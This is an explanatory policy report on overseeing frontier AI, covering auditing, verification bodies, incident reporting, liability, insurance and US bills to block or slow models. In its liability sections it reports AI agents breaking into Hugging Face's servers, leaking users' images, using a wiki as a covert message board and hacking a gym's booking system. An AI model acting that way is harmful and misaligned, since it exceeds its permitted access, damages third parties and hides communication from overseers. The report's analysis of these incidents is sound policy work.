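Financial auditing has had the same conflict of interest for more than a century. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing. Challenging Enron's accounts would have put all of that income at risk. Enron kept large debts off its books and went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen, whose staff had shredded Enron documents, collapsed the next year.

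Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors instead of managers. The partner in charge of an audit now has to step aside after five years. The law also created a public board to set auditing standards, inspect the firms and punish bad work, but companies still pay their own auditors.

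Rules about independence don't help if an auditor fails to look at the primary evidence. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for more than three years EY had not confirmed the balance with the bank that supposedly held much of the money. Someone auditing an AI developer is in much the same position if they read the developer's summary of its tests without running any themselves.

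The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned some factories an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

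Repeat tests would probably catch fewer bad audits of AI than of pollution, because smoke is easier to measure than the adequacy of a safety framework. But a regulator could copy the rest of the scheme without much difficulty, by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers. The FRONTIER Act already included a plan to charge large developers a registration fee.

### Private verifiers or government evaluators?

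For the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act adds a second and more demanding check by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses. It applies to companies that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Under the July text it works like this:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce licenses IVOs after reviewing their methods, their staff and their independence from the AI industry.
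2. Each developer hires an IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including models that the company only uses internally.
3. At least every six months, the IVO assesses whether the developer's precautions are adequate. It sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer has no chance to soften it first.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any weaknesses, and the IVO has another seven to judge the plan.
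5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends the government a summary that includes the IVO's verdict on its plan.
6. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Supporters think private bodies will keep up with AI better than officials can. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), written for an earlier draft, calls them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes that Congress would not have to write technical standards into law. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, stresses competition. Several IVOs would try to improve on one another's methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable.

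Competition among IVOs could also work against safety, because developers choose their own IVO. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a plan that also relied on private assessors, counts roughly five frontier labs. In a market that small, an IVO might have only one or two clients and could hardly afford to lose one. The institute suggests that with so few labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

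The standard that IVOs would apply is also a weak point. Under the July text, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A 1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $100 billion, so the developer's precautions would pass if an IVO accepted that the model would bring society $200 billion in benefits. Developers readily predict large benefits. A victim also could not sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe it had failed to foresee, unless wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Few firms would accept the work if one mistake could ruin them, but with this immunity, the main penalty a careless IVO would face is losing its licence.

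Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act of December also relies on IVOs. In September, he had called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The third major bill, the SAFE AI Act, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the developer released them or used them internally, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The government would also set the safety standards. One sponsor argued that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

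Government evaluators don't depend on AI developers for business, but they can still grow too close to them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia, why its examiners had missed so much. Many of them worked inside the banks they supervised, and Beim's 2009 report found that some had become too deferential to the bankers. Rotating evaluators regularly helps prevent this. Recruiting them is a harder problem, because AI companies pay the same experts far more. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that requiring CAISI to assess every frontier release would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allowed.

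But licensing IVOs doesn't avoid that problem. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether every part of an applicant's plan was adequate, and an agency that can't hire good evaluators will have trouble telling good IVOs from bad ones. Licensing isn't obviously quicker either. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act's July text allows six months to write the licensing rules, then gives developers up to a year from the first licence to hire an IVO. Because there are so few companies to cover, the case for government testing of the most dangerous abilities looks stronger. Private auditors could do the routine work of checking that companies do what they have promised.

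### Incident reports and whistleblowers

An audit may come months after something has gone wrong. Incident reports are faster, and they can protect people outside the company that made the mistake. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own errors in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, and NASA publishes the lessons without names. AI developers share many contractors, tools and test methods, so an accident at one company often reveals a risk at others.

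Under legislation drafted in the Illinois General Assembly, reporting is also meant to let the government assess and respond to dangerous abilities as they emerge. That works only if the definition of an incident covers warnings as well as disasters. Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act would count loss of control as an incident even if nobody was injured, so the imaginary developer Larkfield would probably have to report its model's break-in within 72 hours. Members of the public could also file reports.

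Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and Anthropic learned of its models' April break-in only months later, when it searched the records it had kept. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late unless companies record events as they happen and somebody independent verifies the records. If regulators impose heavy fines for the accidents that companies report, companies have a reason to look less hard for them, so it is safer to save the heaviest fines for concealment.

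Employees can reveal safety problems that a company has chosen not to disclose. American law usually protects people who report crimes or other violations, so it gives little protection to those who report dangerous but legal conduct. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Until that spring, OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press reported it.

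California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. This leaves out contractors and engineers on other teams, who might see just as much. The earlier federal draft by Trahan and Obernolte would also have banned retaliation. ARI (2026) cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" and the summer's break-ins when it asked the Senate in September for mandatory, independent audits.

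A whistleblower may be mistaken or have a grudge, so a disclosure should start an investigation, not decide its outcome. A ban on retaliation protects employees less than it seems to, because a dismissed employee may wait years for a court to enforce it. Many employees will speak only if they can stay anonymous.

### Paperwork without safety

Some critics expect this checking to produce little besides documents. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" in the earlier federal draft. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) argues that more regulation can leave an organisation with less control over its AI. On this account, companies respond to new rules by adding committees, policies and reports. Authority spreads across legal, compliance and technical teams until nobody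 is clearly entitled to switch a system off, and an ethics committee without a veto makes the company look careful while changing nothing. Frimpong provides no data to support the theory and writes mainly about firms that buy AI from others, such as banks and hospitals, whereas a frontier developer directly controls its own models.

There is evidence for part of the complaint, however. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had prepared a safety case and another company had reviewed it, but the document missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people responsible had assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, and had treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise.

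Defenders reply that audits become mere paperwork when nobody checks them and nothing depends on the results. The Gujarat experiment supports this, since the factories' existing audits were largely worthless until auditors were paid and checked differently. A published standard lets outsiders see when an auditor has passed something it should have failed, and a penalty gives the company a reason to fix the fault rather than adjust the report.

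Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a developer could owe up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an IVO, denying it access or failing to file a report. The penalties are weaker than they look because these fines apply only to breaches of the process. If an IVO found a developer's precautions inadequate, the developer could publish the finding, decline to improve the precautions and pay nothing, unless the danger was imminent or the Commerce Department's regulations made corrections compulsory. Customers and investors would at least be able to read the finding. According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's revised version still contains no binding federal safety standards.

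## Who pays when advanced AI causes harm?

Audits and incident reports can expose a developer's mistakes, and fines can punish them, but fines go to the government rather than to whoever was harmed. If an AI agent damages a company's servers, the company recovers its losses only if the developer pays voluntarily, an insurer pays, or a court orders someone to pay. Liability rules determine when a court will order payment. They also give developers who expect to pay for accidents a reason to prevent them.

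Liability has unusually broad political support. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Many supporters of stricter regulation also favour liability, but think current law makes it too hard to sue developers.

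### What a victim must prove

| Rule | What the victim must prove | How the developer can avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed the victim reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a loss | By showing that it was careful enough |
| Product liability | The AI was a product with a defect, and the defect caused a loss | By showing that the product was reasonably safe |
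| Strict liability | The developer's activity caused a loss of the kind that the rule covers | By showing that something else caused the loss |

American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under this formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the size of the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability. A victim needs the company's internal records to apply the formula.

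Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct, so in principle the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. But in design cases, many American states require the victim to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which can be nearly as difficult as proving carelessness.

Strict liability traditionally applies to unusually dangerous activities. A firm that blasts rock near a village must pay for any walls it cracks, even if it took every precaution. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Most victims would then have to prove negligence, and nobody has yet settled what reasonable care in AI development involves.

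Hugging Face would have a fairly strong negligence claim against OpenAI, whose staff let the test continue after a monitoring alert. Hugging Face would still have to show that stopping the test would have prevented the break-in, and quantify its losses. Losses would be harder to quantify for some other victims. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI's agents also leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and used a German wiki as a covert message board. These victims may have been wronged without suffering a loss that negligence law will compensate.

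### When nobody chose the harmful act

In Australia, a man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios, the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer from the class. The man had only asked for a place, and the developer had probably never heard of the gym, so both could argue that they did not foresee the harm. Negligence law usually makes people pay only for kinds of harm that they should have foreseen. The agent itself can't pay because the law treats it as property.

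The problem grows when agents create other agents, because each step away from the original instruction weakens the link between the harm and a human decision. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI launches helper agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful and too general to prove that the user intended any copying. The developer can argue that it sells a general tool with many lawful uses.

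Mukherjee and Chang propose examining the AI's conduct for evidence about the people behind it. A court would consider which goal the system pursued, which consequences it predicted and which safeguards its makers had built in. It would then draw a graph of how the developer, any company that modified the model, the business that deployed it and the user each contributed. In the fitness case, the agent's logs might show that it recognised a locked system and expected somebody to lose a place. Much of the blame would fall on the developer if it had tested for such behaviour and sold the agent without a safeguard, while more would fall on the user if he had switched a safeguard off.

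This method treats the AI as evidence, not as a defendant, so it fits into existing law. But it depends on logs that the developer usually controls. Courts can order companies to hand over documents, and independent audits could supply more evidence, so the Future of Life Institute (2026) goes too far in arguing that proving negligence or a defect is an impossible burden when a few companies hold the evidence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can infer fault from that without examining the software. It might do the same when an agent breaks into a stranger's server, but probably not when a model's bad advice was one of many causes of an accident.

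Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took ordinary care or that nobody could have foreseen the harm, as the website Humanoid Liability points out. The fitness agent's developer could therefore no longer blame the agent's autonomy, but could make almost the same argument by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do.

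### Europe's new rules and the missing directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes on a disc or over the internet. A victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes each easier to prove:

1. If the victim presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
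2. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the victim shows that they are likely. The company may then try to disprove them.

These presumptions directly address the secrecy and complexity of AI. The directive's main limit is that only people, not companies, can sue under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. It would not help a European version of Hugging Face, whose loss would be commercial, and it does not compensate people for discrimination. Developers may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that could matter a great deal for models that their makers don't fully understand.

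A second law would have covered some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue under national negligence rules. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. A rejected job applicant could have used the presumption in a discrimination case, for example. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. That left the 27 member states with their own rules on fault, so the same accident may lead to compensation in one country and none in another. The summer's incidents have renewed calls for a European law, partly because the harm occurred during testing, before commercial deployment, as Jahangir (2026) discusses in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

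### American courts

In the United States, state courts and state law decide most injury claims. The best-known AI case concerns a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge let his mother's product liability claim proceed, and UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats the decision as a sign that courts are starting to regard AI systems as products. But the judge ruled only that the case could continue. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

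In December 2025 the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), written by defence lawyers, noted that no court had yet decided liability in the chatbot cases. More cases followed, and by August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and public danger, according to Axios. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI companies, says existing consumer and product law can do much of what new AI laws would do while Congress is deadlocked.

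Juries can divide blame between a person and a machine's maker. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal crash in which a Tesla driver had reached for a dropped phone while using Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. The jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million to punish the company. Autopilot is much simpler than a frontier model, and only two main parties could be blamed for the crash. If an AI agent caused harm, the parties potentially at fault could include the model's developer, a cloud company, a business that customised the agent and the person who used it.

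### What Congress might change

Several proposals would make such lawsuits easier, and none of them is federal law.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Developers, and deployers who substantially alter or misuse a system | Careless design, missing warnings, broken promises about the product, and dangerous defects |
| Hawley-Murphy bill (October 2026) | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking, with criminal as well as civil liability |
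| CLAIM Act (draft, October 2026) | Developers | Harm that their agents cause |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, December 2026) | Developers | Unintended actions that their models take against third parties |
| Future of Life Institute's model state bill (July 2026) | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, without proof of negligence or a defect |

The AI LEAD Act would change the law least. In claims over a defective design, the bill's text on congress.wiki generally requires the victim to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the risk. A victim of a frontier model might need an expert to describe a safer way to train it, which developers themselves are still looking for. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Victims would then know where to sue, but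 might collect nothing if the developer's assets were abroad.

In *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) reports on the bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy. Hawley wants new AI rules, which puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

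Hashim and colleagues call the liability part of the SAFE AI Act "ambitious". This provision focuses on unintended actions, so it fits the intrusions of 2026 better than computer-crime law, which requires intent. If the final text imposes strict liability, Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI's models broke in and how much the damage cost. The provision may do less about misuse. If a model helps a terrorist make a pathogen, the developer could argue that the provision does not apply because the model did what its user intended. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs also promises civil penalties for violations, but these punish the developer without necessarily compensating anyone.

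Contracts can partly undo such laws, because frontier developers often write terms that move the risk onto the smaller companies that build on their models. The Future of Life Institute has a separate model bill on product liability that would void those terms and treat the developer as the manufacturer, unless someone else had changed the AI model substantially and unforeseeably. Courts could also hold several companies jointly and severally liable. A victim could then collect the full amount from any company able to pay, and that company would have to recover the others' shares from them.

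### A developer that can't pay

All of these rules assume that the developer has enough money to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, has $10 billion in assets and a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution that costs $50 million would halve that chance.

| | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it | Saving |
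|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Larkfield, under strict liability | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Larkfield, under negligence | $10 million | Nothing, if courts accept that it was careful | $10 million |

The $50 million precaution would bring society ten times its cost, so Larkfield would plainly be negligent under Hand's formula to skip it. But Larkfield can lose only its $10 billion in assets, so under strict liability the precaution would reduce its expected losses by only $5 million. Larkfield would need at least $100 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. A negligence rule gives a slightly stronger incentive, because a careful developer escapes liability entirely, but the incentive is still far too small.

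Lawyers call a company in this position "judgment-proof" because it can't pay a court's judgment in full. The largest developers are worth more than $100 billion, so they would have reason to buy this precaution, but they would still reject others whose benefits to society exceed their cost. For example, if a $200 million precaution halved the risk and saved society an expected $500 million, a developer worth $300 billion would turn it down because its own expected saving would be only $150 million.

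The numbers also depend on Larkfield caring only about money. Its managers might be careful because they fear prison, disgrace or the catastrophe itself. But a company that expects a government rescue, or hopes to settle cheaply, has even less to lose than the value of its assets.

### Making developers insure

A government can reduce this problem by requiring developers to insure against harm to others, as most countries require of drivers. Suppose Larkfield had to buy $100 billion of cover. The insurer would pay $100 million on average, or $50 million if Larkfield took the precaution, so it could cut the premium by up to $50 million in return. That saving and the $5 million reduction in Larkfield's own expected loss would together make the precaution worth buying.

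This works only if the insurer can check that Larkfield took the precaution and knows how much difference it makes. If Larkfield paid the same premium either way, it would again save only $5 million. Insurance can even make matters worse if it also protects Larkfield's own assets, because that removes what little reason the company had to be careful. Economists call this effect moral hazard.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the tendency of insured companies to take less care. Insurers can charge careless clients more, leave them to pay part of each loss, inspect them, refuse coverage, fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Trout finds that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, because customers don't punish a company for such accidents before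 they happen. Frontier AI poses this kind of risk, and its developers are also racing for market share and led by founders who may be overconfident.

Trout doesn't expect ordinary insurers to provide this benefit without government help, since typical policies exclude such catastrophes. Trout favours requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual, a single specialised insurer that they would own together. Each developer would then share in the losses from its rivals' accidents, so it would want the insurer to inspect the others properly. With only one insurer, a developer also couldn't avoid a strict inspection by switching to another. Trout adds that insurance works best when the law makes one party responsible without proof of fault, so that the insurer knows whose conduct to watch.

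Trout thinks a broad requirement to buy a little cover for everyday accidents would achieve much less. Customers already push developers to prevent many of those accidents. Insurers competing for business may also set premiums too low, or accept a checklist of safeguards that clients can complete without becoming safer. Trout would bar developers from meeting the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures, because the risk would stay within the corporate group.

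Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. The argument rests on economic theory and other industries' experience, since no frontier AI catastrophe has tested it. The lack of such catastrophes also means that nobody can use past claims to estimate whether Larkfield's risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

American nuclear power is the closest precedent. Operators must buy private insurance for each site, and after a serious accident they all contribute to a shared fund, bringing total coverage to roughly $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any further losses. A similar scheme for AI would cover accidents far too expensive for most companies to pay for themselves, but less than 2% of the losses from a $1 trillion catastrophe.

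### Could the AI itself be liable?

Some scholars have suggested making advanced AI systems legal persons, so that victims could sue them directly. Companies already have legal personhood, which lets them own property, sign contracts and pay damages. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they caused. Supporters hope victims would then not have to find a human who was at fault.

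In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) distinguishes this practical argument from the moral argument that an AI might someday deserve rights for its own sake, and finds neither sufficient at present. Unlike a company, which is a group of people whose decisions can be traced, an AI is something people make and could use to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell the victim to sue the car, which would have no assets to pay damages.

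Lawmakers could require the developer to give each AI a fund to pay claims. But if Larkfield put $100 million into its model's fund and owed nothing more, its maximum loss would fall from $10 billion to $100 million. Halving the risk would then reduce Larkfield's expected loss by only $50,000, instead of $5 million. The fund helps only if the developer remains liable for the rest, and in that case compulsory insurance could cover the claims without making the AI a legal person.

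After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares, the airline tried to avoid liability by suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood, and the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also opposes it. The declaration calls for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. These would punish executives even when their company is bankrupt and a fine on it would not affect them.

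Some scholars propose a middle course between treating AI as property and treating it as a person. Employers generally pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if they supervised them carefully, and the same rule could apply to AI agents. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the employer pays only if the employee has broken a legal duty, and an AI has none to break. Giving agents duties would fix that while leaving a human or company to pay. Chesterman prefers a simpler approach for now, with strict duties of oversight, software whose actions investigators can trace, and proof that the developer can pay. He accepts that superintelligence might eventually force lawyers to reconsider, but by then the harder question might be whether people still had the power to decide.

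### Caution and useful products

Liability can discourage developers from making things that people need. In the 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping-cough vaccine drove several American manufacturers out of the market, although later research did not support many of the claims of brain damage. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault. Vaccines remained available to children, and victims could be compensated faster than through a trial.

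Strict liability can have this effect even when courts make no mistakes. An AI service might bring society $10 billion in benefits, earn its developer $1 billion in profit and cause $2 billion of harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would withdraw the service, and society would lose a net $8 billion. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer would keep selling the service, but the victims would bear their own losses. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill avoids much of the problem by covering only catastrophic harm. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) recommends further study of how to combine several approaches to protect the public while still encouraging responsible innovation.

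Uncertainty about liability can also deter developers. A small company that builds on someone else's model may not know whether it will have to pay for the model's faults, and it is less able to afford a long trial than the model's developer. Clear rules on who pays might therefore help smaller firms, even if those rules increased total liability.

The main economic argument for liability is that it lets developers choose their own precautions. Suppose a regulation required a $50 million testing programme, and a developer's engineers found a way to isolate the model that prevented just as much harm for $5 million. The regulation would still make the developer spend the $50 million, whereas a developer that instead had to pay for any harm it caused could choose the cheaper method. Its engineers would also have a reason to keep looking for better methods, and officials wouldn't need to understand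 the technology as well as the engineers do.

That argument is persuasive for harms like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim is known and the developer can easily afford the damages. It fails for the worst cases, because liability then leaves a developer free to take no precautions. Under strict liability and without insurance, Larkfield would reject even a $6 million measure that halved the risk of its trillion-dollar catastrophe.

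## Should a government be able to block, slow or ban advanced AI?

If a disaster is too large for any developer to pay for, the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent it. Some legislators therefore want officials to be able to stop a developer beforehand. A government could block a model's release, deliberately limit how fast AI capabilities grow (called pacing), or prohibit superintelligence.

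If officials blocked a new model from Larkfield, the imaginary developer, the company couldn't sell it but might still use it to design the next one. A rule to slow development might let Larkfield sell the new model but limit how much more capable the next one could be. A ban would stop Larkfield from ever building a superintelligent system, whatever safeguards it offered.

People can support one of these powers and reject another. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar for taking superintelligence seriously. But he did not endorse their ban and asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

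### Three bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues count three serious federal bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
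| Who tests models | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule before release | No binding federal safety standards, but officials can block a dangerous model | The developer must wait for approval | The model must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| Models used only inside the company | Verifiers can examine them, under the July text | Approval applies to releases | Evaluators test them before the company uses them |
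| Limits on the growth of capabilities | None | None | Officials can require them |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised summary published | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

Hashim and colleagues call only the MONITOR Act a full licensing regime. Under licensing, a company cannot proceed if officials do nothing. Under a 1938 American law, by contrast, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, and the reviewer Frances Kelsey could hold it back only by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies had to wait for approval.

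Models would also have to wait if the MONITOR Act's regulator fell behind. Under the FRONTIER Act, a dangerous model could go on sale unless somebody in government spotted the danger in time. The July version lets the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders that suspend or restrict a developer to address "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that version, complains that the government would learn a great deal but could act only on large events. For example, Larkfield would probably have to report that its model had broken into a supplier's servers and copied customer records, but officials might be unable to halt the model because the breach would not be an imminent catastrophe.

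The SAFE AI Act would give officials more discretion. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the act would also grant emergency authority for "serious and immediate danger". The act is the only one of the three that requires government tests before a company uses a model internally. In September, ARI and other groups asked the Senate for more examination of models before internal use, and for standards set by the government instead of by companies.

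The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in that time.

A blocking power also needs officials who can judge a model quickly. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July FRONTIER text creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in a single line of its definitions. This official would have to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, license and supervise the private verifiers, and define when a model counts as substantially modified.

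Two other legislators, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, want a different department, Homeland Security, to be able to order shutdowns (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). In July, days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

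Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now.

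A new law can limit officials' power if it sets a high bar for using a power they already claim under older, vaguer laws. American courts are more sceptical of a president who claims a broad power after Congress has chosen a narrower one. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills partly because Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes. A law that let officials block only models posing one of Anthropic's listed dangers could weaken their case for blocking a model for any other reason.

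### Influence without a licence

Officials already influence releases without a licensing law. President Trump's June order set up the voluntary reviews of new models but disclaimed any authority for licensing. He described his powers more broadly in September, when he opposed new legislation on the grounds that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Senator Josh Hawley told reporters that the administration was doing some testing "informally", which he welcomed, but he wanted "a little more process around it". His bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to run a testing programme.

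Critics say the reviews have become an unofficial licence. Adam Thierer, who opposes licensing, made that complaint about the secret framework the White House agreed with developers in August. Hashim and colleagues, who favour strict rules, write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The administration's written position, set out in the June order, is still that taking part is voluntary.

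A legally voluntary review can still be hard to refuse. The federal government buys software, controls exports and investigates companies, so a developer has good reason to stay on friendly terms with it. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on the military's use of its models. Anthropic had to go to court to challenge the label. The dispute was over military use of existing models, but other developers could learn from it what might happen if they refuse the government.

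Informal pressure lets officials respond to a new danger within days, but it is otherwise a poor substitute for a licence. A licensing law can set a deadline, require written reasons and let the developer appeal. A developer that delays a model after a phone call from an official has no decision to challenge in court. The public is also poorly placed to find out whether officials let a dangerous model through. In Bovens's terms, the officials are also actors who should have to explain themselves, but informal pressure gives them no forum to answer to.

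### Limiting how fast capabilities grow

Blocking one model does little to slow the race to build the next. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were asking for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

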